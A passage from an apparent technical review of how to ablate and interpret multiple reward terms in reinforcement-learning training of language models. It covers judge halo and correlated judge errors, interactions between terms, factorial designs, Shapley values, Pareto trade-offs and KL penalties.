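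All the scores come from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, which reads the prompt and response and produces a long list of numbers h, its final hidden state. Each score, or "head", is a weighted sum of those numbers, s_j = w_j·h. The developers fitted only these weights at this stage, using ratings from eight datasets. A separate network then uses the prompt to set how much each head counts towards the final reward, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models.

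The covariance between two heads, which measures how far they vary together, is

Cov(s_a, s_b) = w_aᵀ Σ w_b,

where Σ contains the covariances of the numbers in h. Two heads can therefore use entirely different weights and still give similar scores. In the simplest case, the helpfulness head reads only the first number in h and the correctness head only the second. If those numbers have a correlation of 0.8 across responses, the two scores do too. Checking that the weights point in different directions is not enough, because the overlap can come from the shared hidden state.

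The accuracy of the combined reward doesn't validate the labels either, because the network that sets the weights can give the most weight to whichever heads predict preferences well for a given prompt, regardless of their labels. Ordinary preference data is also a poor test of a single head. People often prefer a response that is more helpful, more correct and clearer all at once, so a head might predict their choice because of a quality that isn't in its label. A head might also measure the quality it is labelled with well and still fail to predict the choice.

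A better test uses pairs of responses that people rate far apart on one quality and close together on the others. If two responses differ mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head should score the wordier one higher (convergent evidence) and should distinguish the two better than the helpfulness or correctness head does (discriminant evidence). A head that meets only the first condition responds to the quality in its label, but other heads respond to it too, so an ablation that treats them as separate measures will count some changes twice.

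### Changing the scorer

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge for one score per call. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. About half of the halo remained, perhaps because the judge still read the whole essay each time and could form the same impression of it.

Separate calls also don't correct errors that judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), judges scored criteria one at a time and also scored whole rubrics at once. With both methods, the judges agreed more with one another than with human ratings on all seven datasets with graded scales.

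Using different judges for the reward and the evaluation helps only as far as their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having judges choose the better of two responses. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they estimate the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

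GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A policy that learned to exploit the errors of one of these models could therefore also fool a judge from another company. Ten smaller judges, made from five models with two prompt styles each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

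Adding five smaller judges to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. The errors of a leading model and a smaller open model had an average correlation of only 0.07. Changing only the prompt style did little, since judges with the same style were no more alike than those with different styles. These figures concern errors in overall preferences, so they don't directly measure shared halo, but they are a reason not to assume that different judges form independent impressions.

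*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared three LLM judges from different companies with human raters. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Researchers who used these judges to evaluate a brevity reward would mostly be measuring word count. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness also correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18), which suggests that the judges may share something with the models they rate. That difference comes from a single test on 25 models, with p = 0.04, so it could be due to chance.

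Measures that don't use a judge avoid halo but can measure the wrong thing. Contreras also counted phrases typical of refusals, expecting more of them from models that people rated as guarded. The correlation was −0.42, whereas a valid measure would have given a positive one, and Contreras didn't use the count as evidence. Even a simple count needs checking against people's judgements before it can serve as the second method in a table.

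Researchers can also measure the leakage and correct for it. They would edit answers from the full run, changing one behaviour at a time, and record how every score changes. In the politeness example, making the answers 10 points less polite would lower politeness by 13 and each other score by 3. If the other behaviours leaked in the same way, researchers could calculate from the ablation's row of −13, −3, −3 and −3 that the real changes were −10, 0, 0 and 0.

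This works only if each edit changes one behaviour and nothing else. That is fairly easy with charts, where someone can recolour the bars without moving them. It is harder with prose, since a ruder answer may also be shorter or less clear. People would need to check the edits, as Chen and colleagues did. The judge may also score an edited answer differently from one that the ablated model wrote.

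## What does removing one term at a time miss when terms interact?

A leave-one-out ablation tests each reward term only with all the others present. If two terms interact, so that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present, the effect of removing a term can be far larger or smaller than the effect of that term on its own. Independent scorers and extra seeds don't solve this, because the missing evidence would have to come from training on other combinations of terms.

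### Main effects and interactions

With two reward terms, researchers can train a model on neither, on the first, on the second or on both. Let M₀, M₁, M₂ and M₁₂ be the average scores of these four recipes on some metric. The main effect of the first term is the average of its effect without the second term and its effect with it:

½[(M₁ − M₀) + (M₁₂ − M₂)]

The interaction is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

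I₁₂ = M₁₂ − M₁ − M₂ + M₀

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same ideas to study how several instructions in one prompt combine. Two invented cases show what they mean for an ablation:

| | Neither term | First only | Second only | Both | Loss from removing either | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant terms | 40 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 2 | −28 |
| Synergistic terms | 40 | 41 | 41 | 72 | 31 | +30 |

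In both cases, removing the two terms together lowers performance by 32 points. When the terms are redundant, removing either one alone lowers it by 2 points, and a researcher could easily conclude that neither term matters. When they are synergistic, removing either one alone lowers it by 31 points, so the separate losses add up to 62, almost twice the loss from removing both.

With K terms there are 2^K combinations, and leave-one-out covers K+1 of them. For four terms, the 16 average scores determine a baseline, four effects of single terms, six pairwise interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Five runs can't separate all these. What the ablation measures for term i is

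D_i = sum of I(T) over every set of terms T that contains i,

where I(T) is the effect of i alone if T contains only i, and otherwise the interaction among the terms in T. With four terms, each drop therefore mixes eight quantities. Abdelaziz and colleagues, with five terms, trained 6 of 32 combinations, and Chandra and Ng, with ten, trained 11 of 1,024.

### When either term would do

Real pairs of reward terms can be quite redundant. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without checking its answers. They grouped similar steps in its written reasoning and mapped how the reasoning moved between groups. One reward term favoured tight clustering in this map, and the other favoured short paths across it. They also combined the whole map reward with an ordinary reward for correct answers.

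*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) includes a similar comparison. Its models turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into lists of actions (the SCAN benchmark), or questions into database queries (CFQ). One reward term is for using the right elements, and the other is for arranging them in the right pattern.

| Pair of reward terms | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
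|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and short paths, GRPO | 64.51 | 71.97 | 70.96 | 72.16 | −6.26 |
| Correct answers and map, GRPO | 64.51 | 71.66 | 72.16 | 71.58 | −7.73 |
| Correct answers and map, PPO | 64.51 | 70.18 | 70.38 | 71.06 | −4.99 |
| Elements and pattern, SCAN | 11.88 | 20.97 | 22.13 | 23.44 | −7.78 |
| Elements and pattern, CFQ | 77.42 | 81.60 | 82.73 | 83.44 | −3.47 |

The "neither" column is the model before reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained with neither term, because with no reward every answer in a GRPO group has an advantage of zero, so training leaves the model almost unchanged.

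In the second row, removing either term alone raises the score slightly, but removing both lowers it by 7 points. A leave-one-out table would show only the single removals, which would suggest that neither term is needed. Wang and colleagues ran each recipe once, so the differences of less than a point mean little, but the 7-point gap to the untrained model is much larger.

The two terms may still have taught the model different things. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement with the majority of sampled answers, which reached 71.12, and rewarding low uncertainty, which reached 71.45. All the GRPO runs in their comparison finished between 71 and 72.2. Perhaps this model had about 7 points to gain from these training problems, and almost any sensible reward would have produced that gain.

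The SCAN results also show that a fairly clean diagonal can coexist with a strong interaction. Each removal hurt its own metric most. Removing the elements reward lowered the elements score by 0.77 points and the pattern score by 0.26, while removing the pattern reward lowered the pattern score by 2.69 and the elements score by 0.15. But the two rewards overlapped heavily in their effect on exactly correct outputs. Together they raised that score by 11.56 points, and either one alone raised it by at least 9, so removing just one lowered it by only 1.31 or 2.47.

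Philosophers and lawyers call the general problem overdetermination. If two fires reach a house together and each is big enough to destroy it, removing either one alone would not save it, so a test that removes one fire at a time finds no cause. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about neural networks. If two internal representations play an identical role and a prediction needs only one of them, leave-one-out gives both an importance of zero.

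Geneticists meet this problem when they delete a gene and see little change because another gene does the same work. They call the dependence of one gene's effect on another epistasis. A well-known example is the pair of mouse genes MyoD and Myf5. Mice lacking only one of them still formed skeletal muscle, but in 1993 Rudnicki and colleagues reported that mice lacking both had none. In 2004 Kassar-Duchossoy and colleagues found that the earlier deletion of Myf5 had also disturbed a neighbouring gene, Mrf4. When they left Mrf4 working, mice without the other two genes did form some muscle. The original double knockout had missed this third redundant gene because it disrupted more than the two genes it targeted.

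Two rewards sometimes work worse together than either does alone. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), a model trained on two rewards for answer quality did worse on most metrics than models trained on either one. Removing either reward would therefore look like an improvement, but a developer who removed both for that reason would lose whatever each contributes alone.

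How well two reward terms work together depends partly on the formula that combines them. *G3PO* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a model's scores for the reasoning steps. Under GRPO, a weighted sum of the two rarely gave the best results. A method that considers correctness first and the step scores second beat the best weighted sum by 1.5 to 4.2 points on every benchmark.

### When neither term works alone

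The clearest example of synergy between reward terms comes from *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. One reward term gave a bonus for a correct press, and another rewarded moving closer to the button. With the bonus alone, the arm mostly succeeded only with the green button. With the distance term alone, it reached the right button but didn't press it properly. The success rate stayed below 25% with either term alone but was nearly perfect with both, except under two of the penalties for muscular effort.

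Removing either term therefore lowers performance by about 75 percentage points or more, so the two losses add up to at least 150 points, more than the maximum possible loss of 100. As in the maze example, the distance term probably helps the agent find the bonus in the first place. The synergy also depends on the task. When the arm had to follow a moving target, the bonus alone was enough, and agents with both terms were sometimes less precise. Some of the single-term results come from one run, but the gaps in the button task are very large.

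A claim that reward terms act synergistically has to compare their joint gain with the sum of their separate gains, all measured from the same starting point. Researchers sometimes infer synergy from less. *Effects of Structural Reward Shaping on Biophysical Properties in RL-Trained Plasmid Generators* (2026) trained a model to write plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. With only a reward for coding sequences, 2.4% of the model's designs passed quality control, and with only a length reward, 34.7% did. The full reward did much better, and the paper concludes that the terms act synergistically. But the full reward would also do better than any single term if the terms' effects simply added up.

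In the same experiment, the ranking changed with the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is), without any retraining. The full run did not come first at the lower of the two temperatures, but at the higher one it beat every ablated model, with 78.3% of its designs passing.

### A check that needs no extra training

A leave-one-out table can reveal some interactions if it includes the untrained model. If the effects of the terms add up, the losses from removing them one at a time should sum to the total gain from training. In general,

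(sum of the losses) − (total gain) = sum of (|T| − 1) × I(T),

where |T| is the number of terms in T. This holds because each loss includes every interaction that involves its term, so the sum counts a pairwise interaction twice and a three-way interaction three times. Losses that sum to less than the gain suggest redundancy, and losses that sum to more suggest synergy.

Ye and colleagues' captioning study has the necessary numbers, and its three benchmarks give three different results:

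| Benchmark | Total gain from training | Sum of the three losses |
|---|---|---|
| DCScore | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| CaptionQA | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| CapArena | 22.0 | 48.1 |

On DCScore, the terms look nearly additive. On CaptionQA, the losses from removing each term separately add up to almost nothing, although full training gained 5 points, so any two of the terms seem to be enough to produce most of the gain. On CapArena, the summed losses are more than twice the gain from full training. Most of that loss comes from removing the linguistic term, which also removed the limit on caption length, so the apparent synergy may be partly due to the limit.

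A match in this check doesn't prove that the terms are independent, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. Noise in the full run is also multiplied by K−1 in the difference. If Ye and colleagues' full run had scored −19 on CapArena, as it apparently did in another of their tables, the comparison would be 27 against 15.

Cao and colleagues' results for clarifying questions also suggest synergy, since the losses from removing each of the three terms separately add up to 0.366, but removing them together caused a loss of only 0.147.

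*ProRL* claims that its rewards reinforce one another but lacks the comparison needed to support this. Broad drops could also occur if each reward helped several metrics and the effects added up. The results on the Steam dataset hint at more than additive effects. The full run's IoR was 340, and removing the IoI term lowered it by 196 points, while removing the IoR term lowered it by 223. If these effects were additive, removing both terms would leave an IoR of about −78. Only a run without both terms, or at least a score for the model before training, would show whether that value is plausible.

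### Shapley values

Researchers who have scores for every combination often summarise them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose we add the reward terms one by one in some order and record how much each raises the score when it arrives. A term's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!] × [M(S with i) − M(S)],

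where S runs over all the sets of terms that leave out i. The values always add up to the total gain, unlike leave-one-out losses.

Two terms can be added in only two orders. In the redundant case, a term contributes 30 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 16. In the synergistic case, it contributes 1 point if it comes first and 31 if it comes second, which also averages 16. All four terms get the same value, even though dropping one redundant term loses 2 points and dropping one synergistic term loses 31.

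The same thing happens with real rewards. In Wang and colleagues' reasoning maps, the clustering term has a Shapley value of 4.3 points and the short-path term 3.3. By that measure the short-path term looks quite important, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 points.

Shapley values are still better than leave-one-out at revealing that a redundant term can be useful. *ModelLens* (2026) is a system that recommends AI models for a task, and its inputs include each candidate's name and description. Each of these two inputs helps considerably by itself but adds less when the other is present. Shapley values captured this pattern, which leave-one-out obscured. It is safest to report the interactions alongside the averages. *FACTORS* (Kim, Jeong and Oh, 2025) does this for training settings such as learning rate and batch size, and *HyperSHAP* (2025) compares all subsets of changed settings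 for the same reason.

### Adding terms instead of removing them

Some researchers start with one reward term and add the others in sequence. This also takes few runs, but the credit each term gets depends on the order in which they are added. With the redundant pair, whichever term comes first gets 30 points of credit and the other gets 2. With the synergistic pair, whichever term comes last gets nearly all the credit.

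Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, used this method for a model that writes advertisements at Baidu. They began with structural quality, which covers length and format. Then they added a reward for predicted conversions (the share of viewers who click and then buy or sign up), another for diversity, and finally one for semantic quality, which covers relevance, correctness and compliance. After 150 training steps the scores were:

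| Rewards so far | Structural quality | Predicted conversions (%) | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.937 | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + conversions | 0.834 | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.824 | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic | 0.812 | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

They write that adding one component at a time lets them attribute each change clearly. But the semantic reward seems to add 0.314 to semantic quality mainly because the earlier conversion reward had lowered it. The first model already scored 0.881 without a semantic reward, only 0.054 below the last one. If the semantic reward had been added second, it would probably have looked far less important. The conversion reward added 0.322 to the conversion score when it was introduced, but the last model scores only 0.056 above the first on that measure, and no run tests the last model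 without that reward.

Performance that rises and falls as reward components are added does not by itself show that the components interact. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) added reward components to a currency-trading agent in seven stages. Results got worse at the second stage, recovered, slipped at the sixth and peaked at the seventh, which the paper interprets as a sign of interactions. But the same pattern could occur if each component had a fixed effect, with some helping and others hurting. To detect an interaction, researchers have to add the same component to at least two different sets of other components, and a single sequence adds each one only once.

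### An interaction with the starting model

A reward can also interact with something that isn't a reward. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, reports a pre-registered 2×2×2 factorial, an experiment that tests every combination of three factors with two settings each. The factors were:

- reward type, either a check for correct answers or agreement with the majority of sampled answers
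- filtering, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong
- prior strength, the probability that the starting model's most common answer is correct, set to 0.35 or 0.80.

The effect of reward type was +0.091 in accuracy, and its interaction with prior strength was −0.089. Filtering made almost no difference. These results come from a tabular simulator, which represents each problem by a single number, not from a language model.

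The two figures seem to be regression coefficients, which are half the size of the corresponding differences in accuracy. In Gao's separate comparison of starting models, checking answers instead of rewarding agreement raised accuracy by 0.348 at a prior strength of 0.35 and by 0.007 at 0.80. The average effect of the reward therefore describes neither case well. Gao defines an "interaction ratio" as the interaction divided by the reward effect, which would give 0.98, but the published value of 0.385 is the interaction divided by the effect of prior strength.

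This is evidence that an ablation on one starting model may not apply to another. The experiment used only one reward at a time, so it doesn't show how two reward terms interact. Gao also trained two small language models with GRPO. A reward based on checking answers beat one based on agreement by 0.10 for the model labelled strong and 0.06 for the one labelled weak, whereas the simulator would predict a larger gain for the weak one. But with 50 test problems, these gains amount to only five and three questions, and the "weak" model scored higher before training, so the runs neither confirm nor refute the interaction.

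### Testing more combinations without testing all of them

*CellRFT* (2026) comes closest to a full factorial of rewards. It trains a model to predict how cells respond when researchers switch off a gene, using 11 metrics as rewards. The metrics fall into three groups, which measure how well the model predicts the overall response, tells different interventions apart, and finds the affected genes. The paper tests each group alone, each pair, and all three together. Counting the model before this training, that covers all eight combinations of the groups.

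Used alone, the gene-finding rewards made the model worse at telling interventions apart, and the rewards for telling interventions apart lowered the share of affected genes that the model found. Together, these two groups improved all 11 metrics, which no other pair did. So a reward's harm to metrics it doesn't target can disappear when it is combined with other rewards. Leave-one-out would have tested only the three pairs and the full set, so it would have missed the harm that each group does alone.

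Full factorials soon become impractical, since six terms need 64 recipes. A fractional factorial runs only a chosen subset of them. For four terms, the formula in *Two-phase approaches to optimal model-based design of experiments* (2021) gives eight runs. One suitable set is the four recipes with a single term and the four with three terms. Researchers who have finished a leave-one-out ablation already have the three-term recipes, so they need to run only the four single-term ones.

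To find a term's main effect, researchers subtract the average score of the four runs without it from the average of the four runs with it. Every run counts towards every main effect, so with one run per recipe the standard error is half that of a leave-one-out difference. Pairwise interactions cancel out of the main effects in this design, but three-way interactions do not, so researchers have to assume they are small.

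The pairwise interactions themselves stay mixed together. Write x_i = +1 if term i is present and −1 if it is absent. In all eight runs an odd number of terms is absent, so

x₁x₂x₃x₄ = −1, and therefore x₁x₂ = −x₃x₄.

The interaction between terms 1 and 2 thus produces the same pattern in the scores as the one between terms 3 and 4, with the sign reversed, so the eight runs aren't enough to distinguish them. The same is true of 1–3 and 2–4, and of 1–4 and 2–3. If one of these contrasts is large, a few runs from the other half of the design can show which pair is responsible. A contrast near zero could still mean that two interactions of equal size cancel each other.

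When there are many terms, researchers can start with a Plackett–Burman design, which screens up to 11 factors in 12 runs, one more run than Chandra and Ng used for their ten rewards. Its estimates of main effects are partly mixed with pairwise interactions, so it works best when few terms matter. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) explains, using an invented six-factor example, that the 12 runs preserve nearly all the important information if no more than four factors have real effects. An example in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) follows screening with a test of three remaining factors in all eight combinations. A developer could likewise screen ten reward terms and then study the interactions among the three that matter most.

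### When leave-one-out asks the right question

Many of the runs in a factorial design test recipes that nobody would use, such as a reward for format with nothing for correctness, and a main effect averages over them. A developer who only wants to know whether one term can be removed doesn't need these runs, because the leave-one-out result already includes whatever interactions are present in the full recipe. In the redundant example, it correctly shows that dropping one term lowers the score by 2 points, and in the synergistic example, it correctly indicates that neither term should be dropped.

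*DR Tulu* (2025) used a removal in this way. It trained a model to write long research answers, mainly with rewards from evolving rubrics, plus a smaller reward for citations. At step 650 the training split into two runs with identical settings, except that only one kept the citation reward. By step 1,300 the average score was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it, so removing it for the second half caused no visible drop in the average. The comparison doesn't show whether the model needed the citation reward during the first 650 steps.

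A leave-one-out result applies only to removing one term from the recipe that was tested. Once a developer has dropped one of the redundant terms, dropping the other loses 30 points instead of 2, so the developer needs to run a new ablation after each removal before making the next.

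## Do separate metric movements reflect the model or the task?

Even if researchers trained every combination of reward terms and measured the results perfectly, the scores would still depend on which outcomes the task allows. Two scores may both be able to reach their maximum, one may have to fall when the other rises, or both may come from the same behaviour. Each possibility produces a different pattern in an ablation table, and none requires the model to be organised internally in a particular way.

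### Policies as points

Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores each policy by its average return on each objective instead of by a single total. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. An agent whose policy is on the front can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another.

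To train a single policy, developers have to turn the list into one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) calls any rule for doing this a scalarisation function. The weighted sum of reward terms is the linear version. Removing a term sets its weight to zero, so the ablated run optimises for a different point in the same set of achievable outcomes.

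Where that point lies can be hard to predict from the weights. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a power system whose designers want to double its average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because outcomes can respond non-linearly to the weights.

### Three tasks and their ablations

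Let x and y be a model's scores on two equally weighted objectives, and suppose training finds the best policy. The full run maximises x + y, and the run without the first term maximises y alone.

| What is achievable | Full run (x, y) | Without the reward for x | Change in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score can reach 1 independently | (1, 1) | (anything, 1) | x may fall, y stays |
| x² + y² cannot exceed 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | x falls, y rises |
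| One behaviour produces both scores | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | neither moves |

Correctness and format often fit the first row, since a correct answer can usually also have the right format. The second row could describe a short summary that has to cover two topics, where more space for one leaves less for the other. In the third row, x and y might be two tests that the same correct program passes.

These patterns don't establish that the model has separate, competing or shared skills, because a different internal structure could produce each one. A single mechanism that plans content and format together could produce the first row if it can vary them independently. Two separate skills would compete as in the second row if the answer had a word limit. In the third row, both scores would move together even if the model had two unrelated ways of finding the correct program.

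The first row rules out the extreme case in which the model can only produce x and y together, because the two scores could not diverge if that were true. Many other arrangements are still possible, including ones in which the two behaviours share most of their mechanisms.

The first row also shows that a targeted drop doesn't require a trade-off. Without the reward for x, the outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 1) earn the same training reward, although the second dominates the first. The ablated model could therefore lose all of x without gaining on the other metric.

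### Where an unrewarded behaviour ends up

A real table would have a number in place of "anything" in the first row. That number would depend on the starting model, any penalty for moving away from it, and the side effects of the remaining rewards.

The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the starting one. For a reward R(a) on answer a, the best policy under this penalty is

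π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(R(a)/β),

where π₀(a) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer. Training therefore reweights answers the model could already give. If the starting model tends to produce two qualities together, rewarding one will also increase the other.

Suppose an answer can be polite, accurate, both or neither, and the starting model's answers are polite half the time and accurate half the time. Each quality earns one point, and β is set so that each point multiplies an answer's relative probability by nine. The table compares three such starting models, with results in percent.

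| Starting model | Polite: full run | Polite: no politeness reward | Accurate: full run | Accurate: no politeness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities agree in 80% of answers | 96 | 74 | 96 | 90 |
| Qualities are unrelated | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Qualities agree in 20% of answers | 76 | 26 | 76 | 90 |

"Agree" means that an answer has both qualities or neither. Removing the politeness reward lowers accuracy in the first row and raises it in the last. In the middle row accuracy doesn't change, so the effect looks perfectly selective. The rewards and the penalty are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from how often the two qualities occurred together in the starting model's answers. That frequency could reflect the text the model learned from as easily as a shared mechanism.

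Some recipes leave out the penalty. Ye and colleagues removed it from their captioning recipe because training was more stable without it. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps an unrewarded behaviour from drifting, and the drift can continue until training stops.

A penalty doesn't prevent large side effects either. Wang and colleagues used one in the advertising study, but adding the conversion reward still cut diversity by more than half at a stage when diversity had no reward of its own.

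Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) show in *C-MORAL* that side effects can also depend on how the rewards are combined. They trained language models to improve some properties of a drug molecule while preserving others. Their reward formula has no term for similarity to the original molecule, but they measured similarity afterwards. The table shows the results for one model under GRPO, before they put the property scores on a common scale. The success rate is the share of molecules whose target properties improved while the others stayed stable.

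| Training | Similarity | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary average of property scores | 0.35 | 24.2 |
| Geometric mean of property scores | 0.58 | 39.7 |

A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the whole reward. Gao and colleagues think the ordinary average let the model concentrate on easy properties and sacrifice others. Both runs rewarded the same properties and used a KL penalty, but similarity fell sharply only in the first. A researcher who saw only that run might have concluded that better drug properties require a very different molecule.

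### How much do real rewards conflict?

Researchers often attribute off-target changes to a conflict between two rewards. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such conflicts in individual responses to a tool-calling task. They rewarded correct calls and longer written reasoning (up to a limit), and in a second version also rewarded the correct format. A response counted as conflicting if it scored above the group average on one reward and below it on another.

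Whether a response is labelled as conflicting depends partly on the other responses in its group. A response with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 conflicts if the group averages are 0.5 and 0.5, but not if they are 0.5 and 0.3. When Xu and colleagues kept the responses fixed and enlarged the group from 4 to 64, the label changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Even with groups of 64, replacing the other responses changed 5% to 6% of the labels.

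Rewards that conflict when a response is compared with the average also often agree when it is compared with another response. With two rewards, 88% of the conflicting responses either dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group, meaning that the rewards agreed on which of the two was better. With three rewards, 87% did. Xu and colleagues added these pairs to the training signal, which reduced the measured conflict. The amount of conflict in a run therefore depends partly on the training method.

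The answer also depends on how far training has gone. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) explains that when a model trained on several rewards is far from the Pareto front, the rewards can rise together, but near the front one often has to fall for another to rise. An ablation that stops early could therefore suggest that two reward terms help each other, while a longer run of the same recipe could suggest that they compete.

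Few studies check how close their models are to the front, but the advertising study allows a partial check. Wang and colleagues trained one more model with the same four rewards, but applied the penalties for risky or repetitive wording to the particular words responsible. Its scores were higher on all four measures:

| Model with all four rewards | Structural quality | Predicted conversions (%) | Diversity | Semantic quality |
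|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards applied to whole texts | 0.812 | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Some penalties applied to single words | 0.815 | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

If these differences are real, the first model was not on the front, and some of its lost conversions were avoidable. Three of the four gains are very small, though, so seed noise could change the conclusion.

### Outcomes that no weights select

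Linear weights can miss some points on a Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent must always take the same action, none of the three dominates another. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their weighted sums are

3w, 3(1 − w) and 1.

The larger of the first two sums is always at least 1.5, so no weights will select the balanced action. That action lies in a concave part of the front, between the two extremes.

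In the same example, a tiny change in a weight can cause a jump. At w = 0.49 the best action is (0, 3), and at w = 0.51 it is (3, 0), so one score rises from zero to its maximum while the other falls from its maximum to zero. The three available outcomes are enough to explain this jump, although it might look like a switch between two modes inside the model.

A different scalarisation function can select the balanced action. The Chebyshev function measures each action's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here (3, 3), and a smaller shortfall is better. With equal weights of 0.5, the shortfall is 1 for the balanced action and 1.5 for the others. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), this function found solutions in dents in the Pareto front that linear weights had missed, although linear weights did better in one of the two experiments.

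The dents matter less for language models, because these models sample their answers from a distribution. An agent that takes each extreme action half the time averages (1.5, 1.5), which dominates (1, 1). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy when random choices are allowed, but may miss some otherwise. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this geometrically, showing that the achievable returns in a standard class of problems form a convex shape, which has no dents. These results assume that training can reach any policy, which may not be true for a real network.

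The jump remains even if the model can choose randomly. At w = 0.5 every mixture of the two extremes is equally good, and on either side one extreme is the single best choice. A KL penalty turns the jump into a steep slope. If the starting model chooses the three actions equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model chooses (3, 0) about 65% of the time at w = 0.51 and more than 99% of the time at w = 0.6.

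Averages can also hide what the model does. A mixed policy that scores 1.5 on both objectives never gives a balanced answer. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between cases where people benefit from the average over many runs and cases where each outcome matters by itself. The second case applies to someone who asks a model one question, so ablation studies should report the two averages and how often an answer satisfies both objectives.

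### Trying several weights

Researchers can learn more about the trade-off by running the recipe at several weights than by setting one weight to zero. In the second of the three tasks, where x² + y² can't exceed 1, a weight of w on x and 1 − w on y gives

(x, y) = (w, 1 − w) / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

Lowering w from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the outcome from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.55, 0.83), and lowering it to 0.25 gives (0.32, 0.95). In the first task, both scores stay at 1 for every positive weight, and x is unconstrained only when the weight is zero. A gradual trade-off therefore suggests that the two scores compete, while scores that hold steady until the weight reaches zero suggest that they are compatible. The difference is less clear in real training, because a model may learn slowly from a term with a small weight.

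Ye and colleagues varied the weight on the precision term in their captioning reward while keeping the other two weights at 0.3. The table shows how many points each benchmark score gained compared with a precision weight of zero:

| Precision weight | Gain on DCScore | Gain on CaptionQA | Gain on CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.6 | +1.4 | +10.0 |
| 0.2 | +11.6 | +1.3 | +8.0 |
| 0.3 | +10.8 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
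| 0.4 | +10.9 | +1.7 | +3.8 |

On DCScore, a weight of 0.1 produces nearly all of the gain, and quadrupling it adds little. On CapArena, comparing only weights of 0.3 and 0 would suggest that the precision term hardly matters, since the scores differ by just 1.8 points. But at a weight of 0.1, the term seems to raise the score by 10 points. The apparent repeat of the full recipe differed by 7 points on CapArena, so this 10-point gain needs to be confirmed with more seeds.

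A sweep measures the outcomes that one training method reaches, which may fall short of the best possible trade-offs. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with weights on quality from 0.8 down to 0.2 and the rest on conciseness. For both model families, the paper's method reached better combinations of quality and conciseness than the methods it was compared with. Part of the trade-off in the other methods' results therefore came from the training, since better combinations were possible with the same models and task.

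Sweeps also require more training runs. With four reward terms, trying each at four other weights takes 17 runs including the full run, compared with five for a leave-one-out ablation, before any repeats. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* found that many weight settings led to solutions already found with other settings. In an ablation, a plateau like this is still informative, but it is a reason to start with a few widely spaced weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an approach that uses less compute, in which a single model receives the weights as an input and learns to adapt to them. It also describes methods that train one model per objective and combine the results.

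### What rewarded soups show

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues introduced one such method in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They start several copies of a pretrained model, train each on a different reward, and average the resulting parameters. For two rewards the averaged model is

θ(λ) = λθ_x + (1 − λ)θ_y,

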